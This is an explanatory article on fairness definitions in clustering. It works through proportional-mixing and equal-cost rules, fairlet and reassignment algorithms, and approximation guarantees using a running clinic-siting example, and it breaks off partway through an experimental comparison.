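# Fairness definitions in clustering, and why choosing one is a moral decision

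## How clustering works and where a fairness rule enters

Clustering divides a set of items into groups, called clusters, whose members are similar to each other. It is a basic tool of data analysis, and the items are often people. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026) lists bank lending, recruitment, student evaluation and college admissions among the areas where clustering now supports or automates decisions. An ordinary clustering algorithm considers only similarity, so it can easily leave a racial minority almost absent from one cluster, or far from the service that its cluster shares.

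Researchers in fair clustering, a field of computer science, try to prevent this by adding mathematical conditions to the task. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues started the field with *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (2018, first presented in 2017), which proposed a rule about the demographic make-up of each cluster. They drew the rule from disparate impact, a doctrine of US anti-discrimination law. Other researchers soon proposed different rules, and in the survey *Fair Clustering*, Vakilian finds no single canonical definition of group fairness among them. Two of these rules can give different answers on the same data, so somebody has to choose between them.

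Here, a cluster is always something an algorithm produces, while a group is a set of people who share a protected attribute such as sex or race. Many papers call a group a colour because they draw one group's points in red and the other's in blue.

### Centres, assignments and cost

Most research on fairness deals with clustering around centres. The input is a set $C$ of points and a distance $d$ between any two of them. The algorithm then makes two choices. It picks a set $S$ of at most $k$ centres, with $k$ fixed in advance, and it picks an assignment $\phi$, which sends each point $j$ to one centre $\phi(j)$. The points that share a centre form a cluster. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, give the three standard objectives:

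$$k\text{-center:}\quad \min_{S,\phi}\ \max_{j\in C}\ d(j,\phi(j))$$

$$k\text{-median:}\quad \min_{S,\phi}\ \sum_{j\in C} d(j,\phi(j))$$

$$k\text{-means:}\quad \min_{S,\phi}\ \sum_{j\in C} d(j,\phi(j))^2$$

The k-center cost is the distance between the farthest point and its centre, and no other point's distance affects it. The k-median cost is the sum of all points' distances to their centres. The k-means cost is the sum of the squared distances, so long distances weigh heavily. One point 6 km from its centre adds as much to the total as nine points at 2 km.

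A small example shows how much the result depends on the objective. Fifteen households live along a straight road: six Blue households at km 0, six Blue at km 4, and three Red at km 10. A health service can open clinics at two of these three places, and each household goes to the nearer clinic.

| Clinics at | Total distance (k-median) | Longest trip (k-center) | Total squared distance (k-means) | Blue average | Red average |
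|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 and km 4 | 18 km | 6 km | 108 | 0 km | 6 km |
| km 0 and km 10 | 24 km | 4 km | 96 | 2 km | 0 km |
| km 4 and km 10 | 24 km | 4 km | 96 | 2 km | 0 km |

Minimising total distance puts the clinics at km 0 and km 4. The twelve Blue households then have no distance to travel, while the three Red households travel 6 km each, 18 km in all. Both of the other objectives put a clinic at km 10. The choice of objective therefore affects who travels even before a fairness rule is added. Dickerson and colleagues note that k-median is the utilitarian objective, because it adds up everyone's burden, while k-center is the Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how the worst-off fare under them.

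From here on, cost in the clinic example means total distance, so the unconstrained answer is km 0 and km 4.

In data analysis, k-means usually places each centre at the average of its cluster's members, which need not be a spot where anybody lives. On the road, that would put the centres at km 2 and km 10, with a total squared distance of only 48. Finding the exact optimum is very hard for large datasets, so algorithms often come with a guarantee called an approximation factor, the largest possible ratio of their objective value to the optimal one. For unconstrained k-center, Chierichetti and colleagues cite a factor of 2.

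### Siting facilities and finding structure

Clustering has two main uses, and a fairness rule has different consequences in each. Operations research, the study of how to run things like depots and hospitals efficiently, has worked on clustering since at least the 1960s under the name "facility location". The points are clients, the centres are warehouses, schools or fire stations, and the distance between them is distance someone has to travel, so a fairness rule that adds 6 km to the total makes people travel 6 km more.

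Data analysts cluster records to find structure, and they use distance to measure how much two records differ. A low value of the clustering objective is only a sign that the clusters may reflect something real, and there is no correct answer to check them against. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, contrasts this with classification, where an analyst can compare a predicted label with the true one. He gives the example of points closely spaced along a very long line. Close neighbours should share a cluster, which would put the whole line into one cluster, but the two ends are far apart and should be in different clusters.

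Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have three simple properties at once. The first is that rescaling all the distances does not change the clusters. The second is that every possible division of the points results from some set of distances. The third is that the clusters stay the same when distances within them shrink and distances between them grow.

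Ben-David concludes that, in practice, the method has to suit the task. Someone merging duplicate patient records must above all avoid putting two different patients in one cluster. Someone predicting how a fungus will spread mainly needs to keep neighbouring plants together, and someone drawing school districts needs clusters of roughly similar size. He also argues that in most applications users do not care about reaching the minimum cost and could not tell how far from it they were.

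This makes it hard to judge how much a fairness rule worsens a clustering used for data analysis. If the unconstrained clustering was never the right answer, moving away from it is not obviously a loss, though it may still do damage. Dickerson and colleagues describe a common procedure in which an analyst treats points far from their centre as anomalies. A fairness rule can assign many members of one group to a distant centre, and the analyst would then flag those people as outliers because of a rule meant to protect them.

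### How a decision comes to follow a cluster

A clustering harms or helps people once somebody acts on it. School assignment is perhaps the most direct case, since a zone boundary can determine which schools a child may attend. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo designed zones for San Francisco that each contain several schools. Families can apply only to schools inside their own zone. The main formulation fixes a central unit for each zone and assigns every small piece of the city to exactly one of these centres.

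San Francisco's school board approved a zone-based policy in 2020. Roth reports in *School choice in San Francisco* (2026) that the board voted in October 2026 to move to neighbourhood assignment instead, with a final vote due in April 2027. A child's address would still determine the school, but the city would be divided differently.

Advertising uses clustering at a much larger scale. In 2021 Google tested a system called FLoC in Chrome, which sorted browsers into "cohorts" by the websites they had visited over the previous seven days, so that advertisers could target a cohort without following an individual. According to The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering*, the algorithm produced 33,872 cohorts, each with at least 2,000 qualifying users. It turned each browsing history into a string of bits and, without using cluster centres, kept splitting the users by successive bits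 as long as both resulting groups stayed large enough. Google suppressed 792 cohorts because their members visited pages on sensitive topics unusually often. This was a privacy check and put no condition on a cohort's make-up by race or sex. Google later dropped the proposal.

A cluster can also affect people indirectly, as an input to a later model. Chierichetti and colleagues had this use in mind, with an analyst adding each person's cluster number to the data so that a simple prediction method can work better. Something similar happened in English policing, with segments the police had bought. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, reports that Durham Constabulary paid the data company Experian for postcode profiles. A 2017 study of HART, the force's risk model, acknowledged that predictors such as postcode could be indirectly related to community deprivation. It also described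 a possible feedback loop, in which police concentrate on the postcodes with the highest forecasts and so find more offenders there. However Experian drew up its profiles, a person's segment could count against them in a decision that Experian never saw.

The more steps there are between forming clusters and acting on them, the less a fairness rule about clusters can guarantee. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) introduces a new method for balancing clusters, but warns that balance does not by itself guarantee fair results in recommendation, screening or pricing. An employer who interviews everyone in one cluster of applicants and no one in another has made a second decision, which needs its own justification.

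### What a rule does to the optimisation

A fairness rule usually enters as a constraint. The algorithm still looks for the best clustering, but only among those that satisfy the rule. Suppose the health service decides that no household may live more than 5 km from its clinic. That rules out the plan with clinics at km 0 and km 4, and the best remaining plans have a total distance of 24 km between households and their clinics.

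The standard measure of this loss is the price of fairness, which is the cost of the best clustering that meets the condition, divided by the cost of the best unconstrained clustering. For the 5 km limit it is 24/18, or about 1.33. It can never be less than 1, since the best of a smaller set of options cannot beat the best of them all. (Chierichetti and colleagues put the fraction the other way up, so in their paper a costly rule has a price well below 1.)

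The measured effect of a fairness rule depends on the baseline. In *Redrawing attendance boundaries to promote racial and ethnic diversity in elementary schools*, Gillani, Beeferman and colleagues (2023) simulated new boundaries for 98 US school districts. Their algorithm reduced the separation of White from non-White pupils without raising any family's estimated driving time by more than 50% or letting any school grow by more than 15%. They chose these limits after asking 250 parents what they would accept. Segregation fell by a median of 14%, about a fifth of pupils would have had to change school, and travel times fell slightly. Greater integration appears to require no extra travel here because the new boundaries are compared with the districts' existing ones, which did not minimise travel. A price of fairness would compare the new map with the best possible one.

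Constraints also change the assignment. Without them, every point goes to its nearest centre. Suppose that each clinic can serve only eight households, a capacity limit unrelated to fairness. With clinics at km 0 and km 4, nine households are nearest to the second clinic, so one of them has to go to the first. The total rises from 18 to 22 km, the lowest possible under this limit. Many fairness rules work in the same way. Chierichetti and colleagues illustrate theirs with a point that is assigned to a distant cluster instead of a closer one because the distant cluster needs a point of that colour.

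Two plans in the clinic example tie at 22 km of total travel. The health service can send one Blue household from km 4 to km 0, which gives it a 4 km trip where it had none before, or send one Red household to km 0, which lengthens its trip from 6 km to 10 km. A ratio of totals, such as the price of fairness, is the same for both plans. Dickerson and colleagues complain that researchers hardly ever measure the added burden on each group separately.

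A fairness rule can be so strict that no clustering satisfies it. If every cluster must contain a Red household, for example, three Red households are not enough for four clusters. In San Francisco, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues found that no map could meet the district's other requirements and also balance the zones exactly by race. Mantuano and colleagues address this problem with a tolerance that someone must set between 0, where each cluster must be as balanced as the whole dataset, and 1, where the rule no longer applies. The San Francisco team found that the people involved often could not say how tight a requirement should be, and might disagree about which one to relax.

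### In what sense the clinic plan might be unfair

Before an algorithm can enforce fairness, somebody has to operationalise it, which means turning the idea into a quantity that a computer can calculate and check. This can go wrong even for simpler ideas, such as income. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how the British benefits system measured monthly income over a rolling one-month window, so a claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Kilometres are likewise a stand-in for the trouble of reaching a clinic, and a poor one if some households own cars and others do not.

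Fairness is harder to measure than income because people disagree about what fairness means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness formulas are often disputes over values, and that the people affected can hardly take part because the disputes are conducted in mathematics.

The health service placed the clinics at km 0 and km 4, ignoring colour and keeping total travel as low as it could. Under this plan, only the Red households have to travel. Moving a clinic to km 10 would spare them the trip, but six Blue households would then have to travel 4 km each. Whether the plan is unfair is therefore open to dispute.

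Proportional mixing requires the households at each clinic to reflect the road as a whole, with about four Blue for every Red. Equal-cost clustering compares the groups' average distances, 6 km and 0 km, and makes the larger one as small as possible. Centre representation looks at which group the centres come from, so the plan fails if the Red households should supply one of the two sites. Some researchers ignore groups and ask whether each household has a centre reasonably close by, given how near its neighbours live. Entitlement gives any sufficiently large set of people a claim to a centre they would all prefer, so the plan's fairness depends on whether three households out of fifteen are enough. The welfare-centric view considers how good each clinic is and what its patients gain from going there, as well as distance.

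## The view that every cluster should mirror the population

Proportional mixing keeps each group's share of every cluster close to its share of the population. Dickerson and colleagues call it the most prominent group rule in fair clustering. The best argument for it is that whoever forms the clusters often cannot know how others will use them. Dai, Makarychev and Vakilian (2022), in *Fair Representation Clustering with Several Protected Classes*, note that each cluster often brings its own benefits, such as a particular range of mortgages, and argue that men and women should receive these benefits in similar proportions.

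If every cluster has exactly the same mix of groups as the population, any decision applied to whole clusters affects the same share of each group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are Red and 800 are Blue, so every cluster is exactly 20% Red. Somebody picks a few clusters, for any reason, and offers a loan to everyone in them. If those clusters contain 300 people, 60 are Red and 240 are Blue, so 30% of each group gets the offer. The same arithmetic applies to burdens, such as extra police checks. Even an official who wanted to disadvantage Red people could not do it by choosing among clusters, because every cluster has the same share of Red people.

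The guarantee no longer holds once somebody treats people within a cluster differently. It also weakens when a later model uses the cluster as only one of several inputs, a use that Dai and colleagues also have in mind. Under exact mixing, a person's cluster number alone doesn't help the model infer their group, but the other inputs still might.

The rule is also easy to audit. An inspector only has to count the members of each group in each cluster, and can ignore the distances and the algorithm. Under the unconstrained clinic plan, the clinic at km 0 serves six Blue households and no Red ones, while the clinic at km 4 serves six Blue and three Red. Neither clinic matches the road's ratio of four Blue households to one Red, so the plan breaks the rule.

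### Balance, shares and ratios

Chierichetti and colleagues measured mixing with a number they called balance. For a set $Y$ of Red and Blue points,

$$\text{balance}(Y)=\min\left(\frac{\#\text{Red}(Y)}{\#\text{Blue}(Y)},\ \frac{\#\text{Blue}(Y)}{\#\text{Red}(Y)}\right).$$

A cluster of one colour has a balance of 0, and a cluster with equal numbers of each colour has a balance of 1. The balance of a whole clustering is the lowest balance among its clusters. The population on the road has a balance of 3/12, or 0.25. The clinic at km 4 has a balance of 0.5 and the clinic at km 0 has a balance of 0, so the unconstrained plan has a balance of 0. No clustering can have a higher balance than the population, because a clinic with more than its share of Red households leaves another clinic with less.

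Balance measures how evenly a cluster is split between groups, which is not quite the same as how well it mirrors the population. Suppose four in five households on a road are Blue, and the health service accepts any balance of at least 0.125. A clinic could then have eight Blue households for each Red one, or eight Red for each Blue.

Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, avoided this by giving each group its own lower and upper limit. Write $C_i$ for the people assigned to centre $i$, and $C_i^h$ for those among them who belong to group $h$. The rule is

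$$l_h\,|C_i|\ \le\ |C_i^h|\ \le\ u_h\,|C_i| \qquad \text{for every centre } i \text{ and every group } h.$$

Setting both limits to the group's population share $r_h$ means the group must make up exactly that share of every cluster, while setting the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to 1 removes the rule. In their tests, Bera and colleagues set both limits with one number $\delta$, using $l_h=(1-\delta)r_h$ and $u_h=r_h/(1-\delta)$. They mostly used $\delta=0.2$, based on the 80% guideline in US employment practice.

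That setting allows more disparity than it seems to. If half the population is Red, a cluster of 40 Red and 60 Blue people passes. An employer who hires everyone in that cluster and nobody else would hire Red people at two-thirds the rate of Blue people.

Some applications need only the upper limits. In *Clustering without Over-Representation*, Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues (2019) consider online advertising, where a company clusters keywords to tune its auctions. An advertiser with a large share of one cluster could manipulate the auctions there, so they cap every advertiser's share of a cluster at some fraction $\alpha$. They suggest the same cap for news sources in a cluster of articles, or for people of one background on a committee. With $\alpha=1/2$, no advertiser, source or group can make up more than half of a cluster.

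A cap does not stop a cluster from leaving out a small group altogether, unless there are only two groups. In that case, capping Blue at 80% guarantees Red at least 20%. A cap of one half is impossible on the road, where 80% of households are Blue.

Lower limits alone guarantee every group some presence in every cluster, which suits clusters that bring a benefit but protects groups less from clusters that bring a burden. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and the lower limit is 5%. A cluster of 900 people could contain 45 members of the group, and a cluster of 100 people could contain the other 55. If the police then concentrate on the smaller cluster, more than half of the group gets their attention. Dai and colleagues also allow a lower limit for several disadvantaged groups taken together, which doesn't specify how the places are divided among them.

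Other researchers compare the groups with each other instead of with the population. Mantuano and colleagues extend balance to three or more groups by taking the smallest ratio between any two of them in a cluster. Clusters can pass this test and still be far from mirroring the population. For example, if 100 people are in groups of 60, 30 and 10, the smallest ratio is 10/60, or 1/6. One cluster could have 30, 5 and 5 members of the three groups, and another could have 30, 25 and 5. Both clusters also have a smallest ratio of 1/6, so they pass even with the tolerance at zero, but the group of 30 makes up 12.5% of the first cluster and 42% of the second.

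*Fair Model-Based Clustering* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses differences instead of ratios. For each cluster, it takes the fraction of one group that belongs to the cluster and subtracts the fraction of the other group that does. The largest such difference, ignoring its sign, is the Gap. If somebody picks that cluster, the Gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. For the unconstrained clinic plan it is 0.5, because half of the Blue households and none of the Red ones go to km 0.

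People belong to several groups at once, by sex, race and age, for instance, and Bera and colleagues' limits can cover all of these together. This is useful because limits on one attribute may leave another poorly mixed. In their tests on a bank's client data, limits on marital status alone left a poor mix of clients with and without credit in default. In census data, limits on race also produced a good mix of the sexes, but limits on sex left a poor mix of races. Covering both attributes often raised the clustering objective only slightly more than covering one.

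### Clustering small fair sets instead of people

Simple arithmetic can make an exact rule impossible to meet. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (Arutyunova, Fast and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 999 Red points and 1,001 Blue ones. The two numbers have no common factor, so only the whole dataset has exactly the right ratio, and it cannot be split into smaller clusters that match it. Most researchers respond by loosening the required shares a little. Arutyunova and colleagues keep the ratio exact and leave out a few points from the larger groups. In this example, leaving out two Blue points gives a ratio of one to one. Leaving points out may be harmless when they are records in an analysis, but not when they are households that need a clinic.

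When the numbers divide evenly, Chierichetti and colleagues first build the smallest possible fair sets, called fairlets, and then cluster the fairlets. Any union of fairlets is fair, so the second step can ignore colour. With equal numbers of Red and Blue points, a fairlet is one point of each colour. In the road example, it is one Red household and four Blue.

When there are equal numbers of Red and Blue points and the objective is k-center, the algorithm pairs each Red point with a Blue one so that the largest distance within any pair is as small as possible. It does this by checking whether every point can have a partner within distance $\tau$, and searching for the smallest $\tau$ that works. It then picks one point to represent each pair and clusters the representatives with a standard method, which starts with any representative as a centre and repeatedly adds the one farthest from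 its nearest existing centre. Both points in a pair join their representative's cluster.

Chierichetti and colleagues give an approximation factor of 3 for this case. To see why, let $R$ be the longest distance in the best fair clustering.

1. Each cluster in the best fair clustering has as many Red points as Blue. They can therefore pair off inside their clusters, and both members of a pair are within $R$ of the same centre.
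2. So there is a pairing in which every pair has a meeting point within $R$ of both members. An algorithm can find such a pairing by matching, much as before.
3. Clustering the meeting points costs at most $2R$. If the farthest-point method left one more than $2R$ from every centre, there would be $k+1$ points all more than $2R$ apart. But two of them must share a centre in the best clustering, which puts them within $2R$ of each other.
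4. Going from a point to its meeting point and on to the final centre takes at most $R+2R=3R$.

The bound depends on the choice of meeting point. Chierichetti and colleagues use one of the pair's members, but two points on opposite sides of a centre can be $2R$ apart, in which case this argument gives only $4R$. Arutyunova and colleagues allow a meeting point outside the fairlet and describe the factor of 3 as a refinement of the basic method.

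For ratios of up to 1 to $t$, a fairlet has one point of one colour and at most $t$ of the other. Chierichetti and colleagues find these sets by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, which asks for the cheapest way to send goods through a network. Blue points send units, Red points receive them, each point can have up to $t$ links, and only links no longer than $\tau$ are allowed. In the minimum-cost solution, no link joins two points that both have other partners, because removing it would lower the total cost. The links therefore form stars, each of which is a fairlet with one point in the middle and between one and $t$ points of the other colour around it. The outer points are at most $2R$ from the middle one, and clustering the middle points adds at most another $2R$, which gives a factor of 4.

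The flow method does not find the best fairlets. Chierichetti and colleagues proved that finding them is NP-hard for every fixed $t$ of 3 or more, so no algorithm can do it quickly on every input unless P = NP. Ordinary k-center and k-median clustering are also NP-hard, but here the difficulty already arises in forming the fairlets, before any centres are chosen.

### Keeping the centres and reassigning the people

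Bera and colleagues work in the opposite order. They run any ordinary clustering algorithm, keep the set $S$ of centres it chooses, and then decide afresh who goes to which centre. For the second step they use a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Let $x_{ij}$ be the fraction of person $j$ that goes to centre $i$, with $p=1$ for k-median and $p=2$ for k-means. The program is

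$$\min \sum_{j\in C}\sum_{i\in S} d(j,i)^p\,x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S} x_{ij}=1,\qquad l_h\,n_i\le n_i^h\le u_h\,n_i,\qquad 0\le x_{ij}\le 1,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of people at centre $i$, counting fractions, and $n_i^h$ is the number of them who belong to group $h$. The first condition gives everyone exactly one place in total, and the second is the mixing rule.

Bera and colleagues prove that even centres chosen without regard to colour can work well for a fair clustering. If the ordinary algorithm has an approximation factor of $\rho$, the new assignment has an objective value at most $\rho+2$ times that of the best fair clustering.

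The proof compares two clusterings, the ordinary one, which sends person $j$ to $\phi(j)$ in $S$, and the best fair one, which sends $j$ to a centre $c^*$ that may be somewhere else. Take each cluster of the best fair clustering and move it, as a block, to the centre in $S$ nearest to $c^*$. Call that centre $c'$. Several blocks may end up at the same place, but this cannot break the rule. If every block is between 16% and 25% Red, a merger of blocks is too. As for the distance,

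$$d(j,c')\ \le\ d(j,c^*)+d(c^*,c')\ \le\ d(j,c^*)+d(c^*,\phi(j))\ \le\ 2\,d(j,c^*)+d(j,\phi(j)).$$

The first and last steps hold because a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The middle step holds because $c'$ is the centre in $S$ nearest to $c^*$, so $\phi(j)$ cannot be nearer.

Summed over everyone, the first term is twice the cost of the best fair clustering. The second is the cost of the ordinary clustering, which is at most $\rho$ times the best unconstrained cost. The best unconstrained cost is no higher than the best fair cost, so the total is at most $\rho+2$ times the best fair cost. The linear program finds the lowest-cost assignment to $S$, so it does at least as well as this one. For k-means, which squares the distances, the factor becomes $(2+\sqrt{\rho})^2$, or 9 if the first step is optimal.

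However, the program can split a household between clinics. In the road example, with exact mixing and clinics at km 0 and km 4, the solution with the least travel sends every Blue household to its nearest clinic and one and a half Red households to each clinic, for a total of 24 km. Rounding to whole households sends one Red household to km 0 and two to km 4. This reduces the total to 22 km, but the clinics are then 14% and 25% Red instead of 20%.

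Bera and colleagues bound the error from rounding a fractional solution. Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of groups that any one person belongs to. Rounding can add up to $2\Delta+1$ members of a group to a cluster. It can also shrink the cluster by up to $2\Delta+1$ people, which lowers the number of members the group may have there. With one more allowed for fractions, a group can exceed its upper limit or fall below its lower limit by at most $4\Delta+3$ people. If there are limits on both sex and race, $\Delta$ is 2 and the bound is 11 people. When the groups do not overlap, a different rounding method lowers the bound to 3.

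Errors of this size are negligible in a cluster of thousands, but on a road with three Red households, an error of three would make the rule worthless. Avoiding the error is difficult because, even with the centres fixed, it is NP-hard to decide whether any assignment of whole people meets all the limits.

### From 600 records to millions

Chierichetti and colleagues tested fairlets in 2017 on three public datasets, whose suitability later critics have questioned. They used 1,000 records of diabetes patients, 1,000 of a Portuguese bank's clients and 600 from the 1994 US census, and aimed for a balance of at least 0.5 by sex or, for the bank, by marital status. They ran k-center and k-median on each dataset. In four of these six cases, the balance of ordinary clustering fell to 0 as the number of clusters grew. On the bank data, k-median produced three clusters that each contained only one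 group from $k=12$ onwards.

The fair clusterings kept their balance but had a higher clustering cost. As $k$ grew, that cost levelled off at the cost of the fairlets. This is a weakness of the method, because once the algorithm has paired two distant people, they stay in the same cluster however many centres are added.

With 20 clusters, Bera and colleagues' reassignment method reached a k-median objective value (lower is better) less than half that of the original fairlet method on a sample of the bank data, and less than an eighth on a sample of the census data. In their k-means tests with up to ten clusters, fairness raised the objective value by at most 15% over unconstrained clustering. Rounding made a group miss its limits by about three people at worst, while ordinary k-means missed them by as many as 773.

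The guarantees have improved since then, and they differ a good deal between objectives.

| Objective | Mixing rule | Cost, as a multiple of the best fair cost | Does the result meet the rule exactly? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | Two groups, ratio of at most 1 to $t$ | 4 | Yes | Chierichetti and colleagues |
| k-center | Exact shares, several groups | 5 | Yes | Reported by Arutyunova and colleagues |
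| k-center | Upper limits only | 3 | Within 2 people | Ahmadian and colleagues |
| k-median | Lower and upper limits | $\rho+2$ | Within $4\Delta+3$ people | Bera and colleagues |
| k-median | Lower and upper limits | Grows with $\log k$ | Yes | Dai and colleagues |

The method of Dai and colleagues is practical only for a small number of groups, because its running time rises steeply with each added group. Vakilian reports that improving on $\log k$ in polynomial time would be as hard as making progress on a related clustering problem that has seen none for years. The problem is harder still with pairwise ratios and overlapping groups, where no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation for k-median, even with two clusters, unless P = NP.

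For k-means, Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A (3 + ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*, found almost exactly how closely an algorithm can approximate the best fair clustering. Their algorithm keeps the k-means objective within a factor of $3+\varepsilon$ of the best fair value, for any small $\varepsilon$, when the number of measurements per person is fixed and the algorithm may split a person between clusters. The best known factor was 9 after Bera and colleagues' work, and 5 by 2025. The algorithm starts with far more than $k$ centres, for which a linear program can find a fair assignment with a low objective. It then merges these small clusters into $k$ large ones, which are fair because merging fair clusters produces a fair cluster. Penalising how far the first stage moves each point improves the factor from 5 to 3.

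Cheng and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 3 unless P = NP, even if the points lie on one line. Ordinary k-means can be solved exactly and quickly on a line, so the difficulty comes entirely from the mixing rule.

The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a clustering problem. It places pairs of heavy points on the line and provides slightly too few centres. If the puzzle has a solution, the shortage can fall on a single pair in each part of the line. If the puzzle is far from having one, the mixing rule forces most parts to spread the shortage over many pairs, which makes the clustering objective about three times as large. An algorithm with an approximation factor below 3 could tell the two cases apart, and so would solve the puzzle.

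Researchers with large datasets usually give up such guarantees for speed. Bera and colleagues took just under 30 minutes to cluster 500,000 census records on a laptop. The fastest method of Mantuano and colleagues merges nearby people into single representatives, regardless of group, before applying the mixing rule. On nearly 2.5 million records, it found better solutions than a 2019 fairlet method by Backurs and colleagues and took 0.3% of the time.

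Park and colleagues fit a statistical model that gives each person a probability of belonging to each cluster, so the number of quantities to estimate does not grow with the number of people. They clustered 2.46 million census records in about 253 seconds, compared with 2,218 seconds for the method of Backurs and colleagues. The balance was about 0.90, compared with 0.94 in the population. Unlike earlier methods, their model can also place people who arrive later without solving the whole problem again.

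### The mixed plan for the clinics

The cheapest plan with exact mixing keeps the clinics at km 0 and km 4.

| Households | Clinic | Trip for each |
|---|---|---|
| Four Blue at km 0 | km 0 | 0 km |
| Two Blue at km 0 | km 4 | 4 km |
| Six Blue at km 4 | km 4 | 0 km |
| One Red at km 10 | km 0 | 10 km |
| Two Red at km 10 | km 4 | 6 km |

The total is 30 km, so the price of fairness is 30/18, or about 1.67. Blue households now travel 0.67 km on average, up from 0, and Red households travel 7.33 km, up from 6. Three households have a longer trip than before, and nobody has a shorter one.

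The rule even discourages the health service from putting a clinic where the Red households live. A clinic at km 10 would have to serve at least four Blue patients from km 4 or beyond as well as the three Red households, and the total would be 52 km or more.

Loosening the rule helps only the Blue households. If each clinic may be between 16% and 25% Red, which is what $\delta=0.2$ allows, the lowest total distance is 26 km and only one Blue household has to travel. With a lower limit of 14% and no upper limit, the total is 22 km and no Blue household travels. In each case one Red household still goes to km 0, and the Red average stays at 7.33 km.

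Dickerson and colleagues give a similar example, in which most people in both groups travel much further under mixing, and they argue that the rule can leave everyone worse off. Defenders can reply that mixing is meant to share out benefits other than short trips. Suppose the clinic at km 0 hires the road's only heart specialist next year, who sees only that clinic's patients. Under the unconstrained plan, half of the Blue households could see the specialist and no Red household could. Under the mixed plan, a third of each group could, even though the planners did not foresee the hire. In schools, the mix of pupils may be part of what families want.

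This reply is more convincing for some uses than for others. If a bank clusters its customers to decide which mortgages to offer, a customer far from the centre of a cluster does not have to travel, and access to the offers may well be what matters. In the road example, however, one Red household has to travel 10 km for every ordinary appointment to gain access to the specialist.

The reply also depends on not knowing in advance what outcome each cluster will receive. If the outcomes are known, a weaker rule is enough. Vakilian describes one in which each cluster is labelled with its outcome, and the people who receive each outcome must together mirror the population, even if the individual clusters do not. If both clinics commit to offering the same care, all fifteen households receive the same outcome, so the original 18 km plan satisfies this rule.

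## The view that no group should be served worse by the centres

Under the mixed plan, the Red households travel further than they would if the health service ignored fairness altogether. In 2020 two teams of researchers independently concluded that the field had been wrong to judge fairness mainly by who shares a cluster. They argued that a clustering gives people a centre, such as a clinic, a customer profile or an elected representative, so a group has a complaint if the centres serve it badly.

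*Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations* (Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian, 2020) uses electoral districts to show how mixing can backfire. If 60% of voters support one party and every district mirrors the whole electorate, that party wins every district and the other 40% of voters elect nobody. This form of gerrymandering is called cracking. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala, 2020), the other paper to propose the new rule, instead suggests that mixing might matter most for electoral precincts, while group costs are crucial when allocating resources.

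### The largest group average

Equal-cost clustering, published as socially fair clustering, minimises the largest of the groups' average costs:

$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ \max_{h}\ \frac{1}{|C^h|}\sum_{j\in C^h} d(j,S)^p.$$

Here $C^h$ is the set of people in group $h$, and $d(j,S)$ is the distance from person $j$ to the nearest centre in $S$. As before, $p$ is 1 for k-median and 2 for k-means. Everyone goes to their nearest centre, so nobody has to pass one clinic to reach another.

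Under the unconstrained plan, the Red households have the largest average distance, at 6 km. If either clinic moves to km 10, the Red households no longer travel, and the largest average falls to 2 km, for the Blue households. Equal-cost clustering therefore puts one clinic at km 10. The total distance is then 24 km, and the price of fairness is about 1.33, compared with 1.67 for exact mixing.

Dividing each group's total distance by the group's size is essential. If the health service compared the totals instead, it would find 18 km of Red travel under the old plan and 24 km of Blue travel under the new one, and would leave the clinics where they were. But dividing by size also makes a tiny group count as much as a huge one. If only one Red household lived at km 10, the rule would still put a clinic there, adding 24 km of Blue travel to save that household 6 km, which is a price of fairness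 of 4.

### A fairer version of k-means

Most people who run k-means use Lloyd's algorithm, which alternates between assigning points to centres and moving the centres. Ghadiri and colleagues changed only the second step and called the result Fair-Lloyd. For two groups, $A$ and $B$, it works as follows.

1. Start with $k$ centres, usually chosen at random.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
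3. Keep these clusters fixed and move the centres to wherever the larger of the two group averages is smallest. (Lloyd's algorithm would move each centre to the average position of its cluster's members.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

Step 3 is easier than it looks. Within a cluster, let $\mu_i^A$ and $\mu_i^B$ be the average positions of the members from each group. The best centre must lie on the straight line between them, because from any point off the line, moving to the nearest point on it lowers the cost for both groups. Ghadiri and colleagues also show that a single number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 fixes the position of every centre at once:

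$$c_i=\frac{\gamma\alpha_i\,\mu_i^A+(1-\gamma)\beta_i\,\mu_i^B}{\gamma\alpha_i+(1-\gamma)\beta_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of group $A$ that belongs to cluster $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the same for group $B$. Raising $\gamma$ moves all the centres towards group $A$, so $A$'s average cost falls and $B$'s rises. The algorithm searches for the value at which they are equal. Sometimes there is none, because one group has the higher cost even when every centre sits at that group's own average position. The centres then stay there and the costs remain unequal.

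Like Lloyd's algorithm, Fair-Lloyd can stop before finding the best centres. Suppose centres can go anywhere on the road, and the first cluster contains only the Blue households at km 0. Lloyd's algorithm puts the second centre at km 6, which gives an average squared distance of 2 for Blue and 16 for Red. Fair-Lloyd moves it to about km 7.5, where both averages are about 6.2. Every household is still closest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops. But centres at km 2 and km 10 would be better for both groups, with averages of 4 for Blue and 0 for Red. Trying many starting points reduces this risk, and Ghadiri and colleagues used 200.

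They compared the two algorithms on 48,842 US census records (the Adult dataset), 13,232 photographs of celebrities (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and 30,000 records of credit card clients.

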